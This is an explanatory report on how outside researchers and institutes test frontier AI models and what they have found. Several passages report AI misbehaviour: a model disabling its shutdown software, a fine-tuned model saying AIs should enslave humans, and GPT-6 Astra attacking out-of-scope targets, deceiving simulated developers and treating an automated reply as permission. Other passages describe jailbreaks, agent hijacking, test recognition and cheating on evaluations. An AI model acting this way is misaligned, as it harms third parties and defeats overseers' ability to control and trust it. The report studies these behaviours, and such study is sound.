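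Some evidence suggests there is no delay at all. The Israeli security company A Security planted flaws in web applications and had seven models try to exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash exploited 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But A Security ran every model inside its own attack system, which may suit some models better than others, and it tested none of Anthropic's. Safeguards may also have held the closed models back. The test is good evidence of which model would be most useful to an attacker using that system, but weaker evidence of what the closed models could do without safeguards.

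The delay may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Mozilla put open models three to six months behind in September 2026, and that tighter chip controls and obstacles to distillation could extend the gap to nine months. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese developers deny relying on it, but if they do rely on it, American companies that protect their models from copying are also making outsiders wait longer for an open substitute.

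### What independent groups have found

Once Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, many groups could test the same model. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a closed competitor and had restricted access to Mythos, so it had reasons to stress the danger of open release.

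Anyone who doubts Anthropic's figures can repeat the work, and others soon published figures of their own. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute released an evaluation that rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model refused no task and completed three of the scenarios at least once. In separate tests, it got correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which Irregular had told it not to do.

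Outsiders can also study how a model behaves when no attack is involved. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public API. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in 39% of tests where the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. DeepSeek provided no money, free computing or special access. However, the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so Fangcun could not be sure that it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

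Academic researchers have made discoveries that the developers had not announced. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, claiming for example that AIs should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o did not. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

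The researchers trained GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sold to customers, so they did not need the model's weights to discover the effect. They also found a weaker form of it in an open-weight Qwen model. OpenAI's researchers later linked the effect to patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity. Outsiders could not have examined those patterns in GPT-4o, but they could look for similar ones in open models.

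Research on persuasion uses both kinds of access. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The team, which included AISI researchers, could retrain open-weight models directly.

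To answer some questions about AI risk, researchers need a laboratory more than they need a model's weights. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to building viruses. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. About 5% of the language-model group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. The language-model group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A later analysis estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the data were also compatible with no benefit or with more than a doubling.

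An outsider could recruit novices and rent a laboratory for a trial without any developer's permission. But if the participants used ordinary accounts, the results would reflect both the models' knowledge and the developers' biology filters. To separate the two, the researchers would need open-weight models or an exemption from the filters.

### What an open model can stand in for

Tests on an open-weight model provide the best possible evidence about its risks. They are also good evidence about what attackers can already do, since attackers can download the model too. The abilities they reveal are a minimum for what frontier models can do. Researchers can also use the model to discover that a kind of fault exists and to develop ways of finding it. A downloaded copy stays the same throughout a study, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model partway through.

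Testing an open model is a poorer guide to how a particular closed model behaves. Fangcun's 39% figure comes from one DeepSeek model in one kind of test, and is no reason to expect the same figure from Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Researchers also can't learn from an open model how well a company's filters work or how often its staff catch misuse.

Models with similar general ability can still differ in dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned partly from Claude's outputs, from which Anthropic's filters remove advanced hacking. This would explain why K3 did well on popular benchmarks but badly on exploits. It is only a hypothesis, and Z.ai showed a month later that an open model can be strong at both. But if the hypothesis is right, researchers who used K3 as a substitute for Claude would have underestimated Claude's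 hacking ability, which was what worried them most.

### What stands in the way of testing closed models

Anyone with an account can test a closed model's ordinary behaviour, and much useful testing requires no further access. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI put to about 30 frontier models, in partnership with CAISSI (formerly CAISI). The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, which a tester can learn from the replies alone.

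Testing the safeguards is riskier for the researcher. Such a test involves trying to get around them, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid, and the company can close the researcher's account. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen (2024) reported that the image company Midjourney banned Southen while he was investigating how readily its product reproduced scenes from films.

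Many companies also hide the chain of thought. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and it warned some who tried to extract the full text that they could lose access. Companies have a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, because competitors could train on it. But this also prevents outside testers from reading the text where a model is most likely to mention that it has recognised a test.

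A company may retire a model before others have checked the research on it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a coding model on which about a hundred academic papers relied. Reproducing those papers' results depended on OpenAI keeping the model available. After researchers complained, it did so for them through a special programme.

Most researchers cannot test a model whose release is restricted. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is a serious benefit, and wider access could have helped attackers find the same flaws first. But even if the restriction was justified, researchers who were not invited could not check Anthropic's claims about the model.

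Ordinary customers cannot test GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily. It published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted partners, and then released the weights to everyone. Releasing the weights let outsiders check Z.ai's claims but also made the model available to attackers.

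### Safe harbours for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two promises that developers could make to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing what they find. The legal promise is not to sue these researchers, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts for this work.

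The hard part is deciding who counts as a researcher, since an attacker can claim to be one. If the company alone decides, it can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or at least give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Their later proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), adds standard flaw reports and a centre to pass them on, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

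Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover some academic work on model safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, but such programmes have often required an application or invitation, and they give researchers permission to test only what the company wants tested. Some have also bound participants to secrecy, which may prevent them from publishing their results.

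A full safe harbour would remove researchers' fear of a lawsuit or a closed account. That would help most with questions outsiders can already investigate through ordinary access, such as how easily a filter fails. Researchers would still need the developer's permission to have the filters switched off, see the chain of thought or join Project Glasswing.

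## What company documents and physical traces reveal

Outsiders can learn some things about a model without prompting it. They can read what its developer has published, and they can use evidence from chips, electricity use and buildings to estimate some of what the developer has not disclosed. Neither method requires permission, but the first works only if the developer has published something.

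### Developers' reports and outsiders' studies

A company that releases a model usually publishes a document, often called a model card or system card, that describes the model and gives some test results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares these documents with studies by outsiders. It draws on 186 reports that developers published alongside their models and 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of which were produced entirely by outsiders. The comparison covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

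Each source was scored from 0 to 3 on a topic. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 meant a vague mention such as "we check for bias", a 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail for readers to understand the result in context. The scores measure how much detail a source contains, not how good the tests were. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' work averaged 2.64.

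Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper found by searching for bias was almost certain to describe a bias test in detail, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out. The figures are better evidence of where to find detailed information than of who does more careful work.

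Outsiders filled the gaps best on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can measure by sending prompts to a released model. On other topics they need facts that only the developer has. They can't learn from prompts how many people labelled the training data, in which countries, or for what pay. Only 8% of developers' reports covered this labour, and outsiders had published very little about it. To work out a model's carbon emissions, outsiders need to know how much computing the developer used and where. An employee of one developer told the researchers that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code.

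Developers used to publish more about their models' environmental impact. Scores on this topic averaged 2.25 for the four sampled models from the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. So developers are able to report this impact, but many have stopped. The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers, and one said the environment had become a "touchy subject" on which companies feared looking bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

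Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. So their results don't show that outsiders could fill the same gaps for the most dangerous abilities, which are harder to test through an ordinary account.

### Counting disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of disclosures. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing a model's final training run used. Seven companies prepared their own transparency reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and checking the agents' findings by hand.

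Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the measure. The team made the criteria for several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14.

Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Other cases are harder to judge. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, while Anthropic's fell by 5 points and Google's by 6. If stricter questions were the only cause, these scores would probably have fallen by more similar amounts.

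Companies usually publish some results from their risk tests, but often without the prompts and code that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from ability and how much from having seen the answers. Companies were also especially secretive about their training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release.

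Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee much other disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open models, averaged only 30.

Outsiders can sometimes get information by asking for it. When the index team first requested reports in 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. IBM's score of 95 in 2025 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that compete to build the most capable models and fear helping their rivals may not follow its example.

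Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) confirms that frontier developers are disclosing less, and adds that independent tests don't always support what developers report. For example, CAISI's results put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind the frontier than DeepSeek's own figures did.

### Promises too vague to check

Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Most did so after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

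This standard is demanding, and it follows an earlier proposal that one of the study's authors helped write. Young companies in a young field are unlikely to score well on it. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most could improve a lot by copying one another.

The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for outsiders than the low scores. Companies often write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and don't make clear who decides. Suppose a company promised to consider a pause if a risk became severe, and then released a worrying model without pausing. Even an investigator with all the company's records might not be able to show that it broke its promise, because the company could answer that the risk wasn't severe, or that it did consider a pause.

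Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a developer that promises very little in its framework has little it can be fined for violating.

### Why documents are a poor guide to practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade what companies do, not just their written policies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until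 scientists agree that it is safe, so the grades partly reflect a company's views on policy.

The evidence came mostly from public sources, supplemented by a 35-question survey. Three questions covered companies' internal use of their own models, which outsiders know least about. Five of the nine companies replied. xAI, which had responded to earlier surveys, did not. Outsiders can lose this kind of information whenever a company stops answering.

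The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. For example, it could not grade how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

A written policy can make a company look better than it is. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Anyone who used last year's frameworks to predict what these companies would do this year would have been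 wrong about one of the most important promises in them.

Documents can also leave out good work. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that OpenAI and Anthropic test very intensively for sensitive content, yet OpenAI's reports averaged only 1.29 out of 3 on that topic and Anthropic's 1.33. If this person was right, the companies had done much more testing than they described. When a company's documents don't mention a test, outsiders can't tell from them whether the company never ran it or ran it and kept the results to itself. In the second case, the company may know about a danger and be hiding it.

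These reviews are also slow. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. The Future of Life Institute was quicker, publishing in July on evidence collected up to 3 June. Even that delay is too long for someone deciding whether to rely on a model released last week.

### Estimating training compute

Outsiders can try to work out some of what companies don't disclose, and they have had most success with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so the figure is a rough guide to capability. *Estimation*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, describes the main methods for estimating training compute.

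One method starts from the hardware:

C = n × t × f × u

Here C is the training compute, n is the number of chips, t is how many seconds each chip ran, and f is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation, u, is the share of that maximum the chips achieve. It is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

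Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format, which Epoch AI assumed OpenAI had used. It also assumed a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

C = 2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

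The margin of error depends on how many inputs are guesses. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, each with a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time.

| What outsiders know about the training run | Epoch AI's label | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, or everything except utilisation | Confident | Within a factor of 3 |
| Chips and time, but not a detail such as the number format | Likely | Within a factor of 10 |
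| Only credible guesses about chips and time | Speculative | Within a factor of 31 |

If utilisation were the only guessed input for ImageGPT, the true figure should lie between about 2.7 × 10²¹ and 2.4 × 10²². But the number format was also a guess, so a range of 8 × 10²⁰ to 8 × 10²² may be safer.

Utilisation is the smallest source of error. Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models in one of its analyses, so it has to assume a value for most models. In an earlier guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models. If the true value were 50%, a compute estimate based on 30% would be too low by a factor of less than two. Not knowing how many chips a company used, or for how long, can introduce a much larger error.

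Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from the model's size and training data when it has that information. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the model's weights), multiplied by the amount of training data and the number of passes through it. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, but outsiders still rely on the developer to disclose how much data it used. Developers of closed models often publish neither figure.

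Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate of training compute, based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. An estimate that could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction spans a nearly thousandfold range. That is precise enough to distinguish GPT-4 from a student project, but not to compare it with a close rival or to enforce a law that applies above a fixed amount of compute.

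The same limit applies to closed models of 2026. If a developer doesn't disclose a model's size, training hardware, training time or amount of training data, outside estimates of its training compute will be speculative, however careful the arithmetic. Better leaks would narrow the range of estimates, but outsiders would then depend on someone inside the company.

Researchers who know almost nothing about a model's training can estimate its training compute from its test scores. They fit a curve of test score against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches the new model's score. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates in studies of how compute affects performance, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two. For the same reason, they don't help someone who wants to use compute to learn how capable a model is.

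### Reading a data centre from outside

Data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images can show a site's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and outsiders can follow construction from month to month. Planning permits and records of grid connections may reveal how much power the site can draw. Outsiders can use that figure to estimate how many chips the site could hold.

Epoch AI has a formula that goes the other way, from chips to power:

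P = n × w × s × e

Here n is again the number of chips and w is the power of each. The term s accounts for the other parts of the servers and is about 1.82, a value Epoch AI takes from a common Nvidia server. The term e accounts for cooling and other building overheads and was about 1.08 in 2025.

An outsider who knows a site's power can run the formula backwards to estimate how much computation it could perform. A hypothetical 100-megawatt site could hold about 73,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw 700 watts each. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 30 to 50% utilisation, they could perform between 1.7 and 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

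This calculation gives a good estimate of how much computing a site can do, but it is a poor guide to how the owner used that capacity. Outsiders may guess the wrong chip, which matters because newer chips do more computing per watt. A permit states the most power a site may use, which can be well above what it actually uses. A company can also split a site between training a new model, running experiments and answering customers' questions, or spread one training run over several sites. A satellite image could therefore show that a company has the capacity to train a much larger model long before outsiders know whether it is doing so.

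Outsiders can estimate spending in a similar way. ImageGPT's 2,500 chip-days come to 60,000 chip-hours, so at a rental price of, say, $2 an hour, the training run would have cost $120,000. This estimate leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments, data and staff, and any error in the estimated chip time makes it wrong too. Stock-market rules require listed companies such as Meta and Alphabet to publish their total investment, which helps in judging the scale of their plans but does not show what a particular model cost.

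Reuel and colleagues hold that only developers can report authoritatively on costs and infrastructure. Epoch AI's methods are consistent with this, since they produce rough estimates rather than authoritative reports. Whether outsiders must rely on the developer depends on how precise they need to be. They can often see that one company is building at ten times the scale of another, but they need a company's records to learn how much electricity a particular training run used.

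### What leaves no trace outside

Physical evidence is harder to withhold than documents. A company can stop publishing its energy use or answering a survey, as some have done, but it can't easily conceal a large building with its own substation. However, outsiders can't learn much from the building about how dangerous the company's models are. If two companies used the same chips for the same number of days, their sites would look identical from above, even if only one had trained its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack.

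Documents can describe training methods, but only as far as the developer chooses. Outsiders who have the model can test it for the effects of those methods. Unpublished test results are harder for outsiders to learn, because they can't be inferred from physical evidence such as power use. Employees or investigators with access to unpublished records may know them.

A company can also run an unreleased model internally on the same chips that serve its customers, so even an exact count of those chips would not reveal that the model exists.

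## Tests before release on the developer's terms

AISI, CAISI and a few private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, test closed models before the public can use them, sometimes with the safeguards off. These testers can answer questions that ordinary customers can't, but the developer usually decides which version of the model they get, how long they have it, and how much help they receive.

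### From agreement to publication

Testing before release begins with an agreement between the developer and the evaluator. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with CAISI and AISI as voluntary, and AISI also calls its work with OpenAI and Anthropic voluntary. AISI added a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Private evaluators negotiate their own contracts, and Brundage and colleagues say that developers can strongly influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and what the evaluators publish.

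According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, staff design the tests, decide how to score them and draft the report before they receive the model. This saves time and makes it harder to change the pass mark after seeing the results. Each company and exercise has a code name, and only staff who need to know about a test can see its details.

The developer then supplies one or more versions of the model. AISI wants both the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to switch the safeguards on and off and to train the model further. With both versions, testers can tell whether a model fails at a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it refuses, which AISI calls essential. Developers have promised less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry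 body, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which suggests only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

Testers may also get a different version from the one customers get, because the developer can keep changing the model until release. If the changes are large, the results describe a model that nobody will use. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, which would give it more time, but it did not know how to define "similar".

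During the test, AISI wants to talk regularly with the company's own testers and see their results, so that it can check its own against them. Evaluators sometimes get only an assurance about the company's results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention that OpenAI assured METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This assurance had some value, but METR could not use it to check OpenAI's work.

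AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release, while there is still time to fix problems, and the public learns of them later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the card included AISI's finding that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task. AISI published its own account on 28 September.

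TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra but published its findings two weeks after the release. The British prime minister saw them before the public did. People who rely on AISI for warnings therefore depend on the government's publication decisions as well as the developer's cooperation.

### Days instead of weeks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get only days. Such claims need checking, because their paper says in one place that outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in another that the testers had one week.

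miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the original documents. Anthropic's system card says that AISI got an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and the model launched on 29 September. So AISI had at most a week before launch. miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and checked only part of it, but the quotations make it possible to trace each figure. The table gives some of the clearer cases.

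| Model | Tester | Time for testing | Whose document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one-week window | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator | 8 days | OpenAI's |

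Some figures that appear to conflict may agree. For OpenAI's o3, the company's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, which are the same if OpenAI counted working days. Other figures may overstate the time testers had, because a tester who receives a model seven days before launch may have to report several days before launch. The list also leaves out the many tests whose length nobody disclosed, so it can't show what is typical.

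According to its 2024 account, AISI can run automated tests within a few days, though checking and reporting bring the total to one or two weeks. Tests in which staff adapt their methods to the model and look for new ways round its safeguards take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, with teams of outside experts and sometimes human volunteers, take several weeks. By these estimates, three working days with Opus 4.6 were enough for automated tests and little else, although AISI may have become faster since 2024.

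AISI's newer tests also take longer to run. When GPT-6 Astra was tested on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, the median successful attempt lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. A tester can run many attempts at once, but three days barely leaves time to find a mistake in the set-up and start again.

### What the testers found

AISI published detailed results on Claude Mythos Preview, along with the news that it was the first model to completely take over a simulated network. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, because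 it got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial equipment.

Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that by 13 May AISI had seen Mythos complete The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in about 3 of 10. The report is secondhand and describes its figures as unconfirmed. If they are correct, the model's failure on Cooling Tower in April did not show the limit of what it could do about a month later.

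AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and took over The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5's small lead doesn't mean much, because Mythos Preview's score here is a few points below the 73% that AISI first published. The more useful finding is that the two models performed similarly. Only someone who had tested both could tell other researchers that GPT-5.5 was a reasonable substitute for Mythos Preview.

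The September tests of GPT-6 Astra looked at behaviour more than ability. AISI put the model in a simulation with its cyber classifiers off and gave it a security task with a limited set of permitted targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack outside those targets in 29.2% of runs, tampering with software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive simulated software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

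Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra attacked less often, but still did so occasionally.

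A customer could not have got these results with an ordinary account, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks. The results show what those safeguards have to prevent and how serious a failure would be, but not how often the public version would attack anyone.

Socket describes a different simulation in which monitors raised 34 serious flags against Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 against GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found a kind of misconduct in which Astra was much worse, although these figures alone would have made it look like the better-behaved model.

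In other cases, outside testing has supported the developer. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. AISI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, although AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do so. After seeing the results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A small company could not have tested the model itself, but it can follow that advice.

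The private evaluator Irregular found a similar jump on different tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two testers using separate methods are less likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

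CAISI's best-known discovery concerns the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI got early access to the product and continued testing it after release. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using.

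Early access helped CAISI understand how the product worked, but a skilled outsider might have found the same flaws, because CAISI attacked the released version. OpenAI chose this example to show that the partnership works, so we can't tell from it how often such tests find nothing.

Developers have given the institutes some access and information that customers can't buy. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI and CAISI test several versions of their safety classifiers and told them about known weaknesses and the design of the safeguards. AISI has also tested the monitors that frontier companies use internally on their own models. Customers can't test these monitors, which matter most for internal models, and they can't use those models either.

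### When access doesn't settle the question

Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided that it would need significant time to develop suitable experiments and gave no formal assessment. The decision was responsible, but it left the public without an assessment from one of the few organisations that specialise in testing whether models deceive people.

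METR had a different problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Such an estimate requires tasks hard enough that the model fails some of them, and a developer can't fix a shortage of those tasks by providing more access.

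A model's behaviour can also make a test hard to interpret. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may not reflect ability alone. The main problem with its Astra test was that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour in the real world. It built the test using knowledge of earlier incidents and warns that this method won't catch kinds of failure that no previous model has shown.

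A test of ability can be more conclusive when the model succeeds than when it fails. If GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a network 12 times out of 12, it can take over that network. AISI treats its results as a minimum, since a better set-up, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. But what a success shows still depends on the test conditions. A fault in the network's router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard protections because it did not work well in the simulation.

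OpenAI accepts a similar limit on its own tests. Six days after it published the Astra system card, it added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Because tests have this limit, AISI does not certify models as safe. In 2024 AISI thought the science was too young for certification, and its later results give little reason to change that view.

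### A scale of access

Reports of outside testing often leave out what the testers had to work with. Charnock and colleagues propose describing the testers' access to the model, their information about it, and the time they had. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
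| AL1 | Exchange text with it, read its chain of thought, use versions without refusals or filters | Its standing instructions, broad topics in its training data, assertions about internal tests, how well its filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Train it on the tester's own data, see the probabilities of its words and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its internal tests, how the model connects to tools | At least 20 business days |
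| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal computations, choose the training method, examine the filters directly | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

The levels don't match the older division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues counted further training as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put ordinary further training in the grey-box category, because a developer can offer it as a service without letting the tester see the model's internals. An evaluator with AL2 would have access to further training, which was the most effective tool against hidden abilities in AISI's auditing game.

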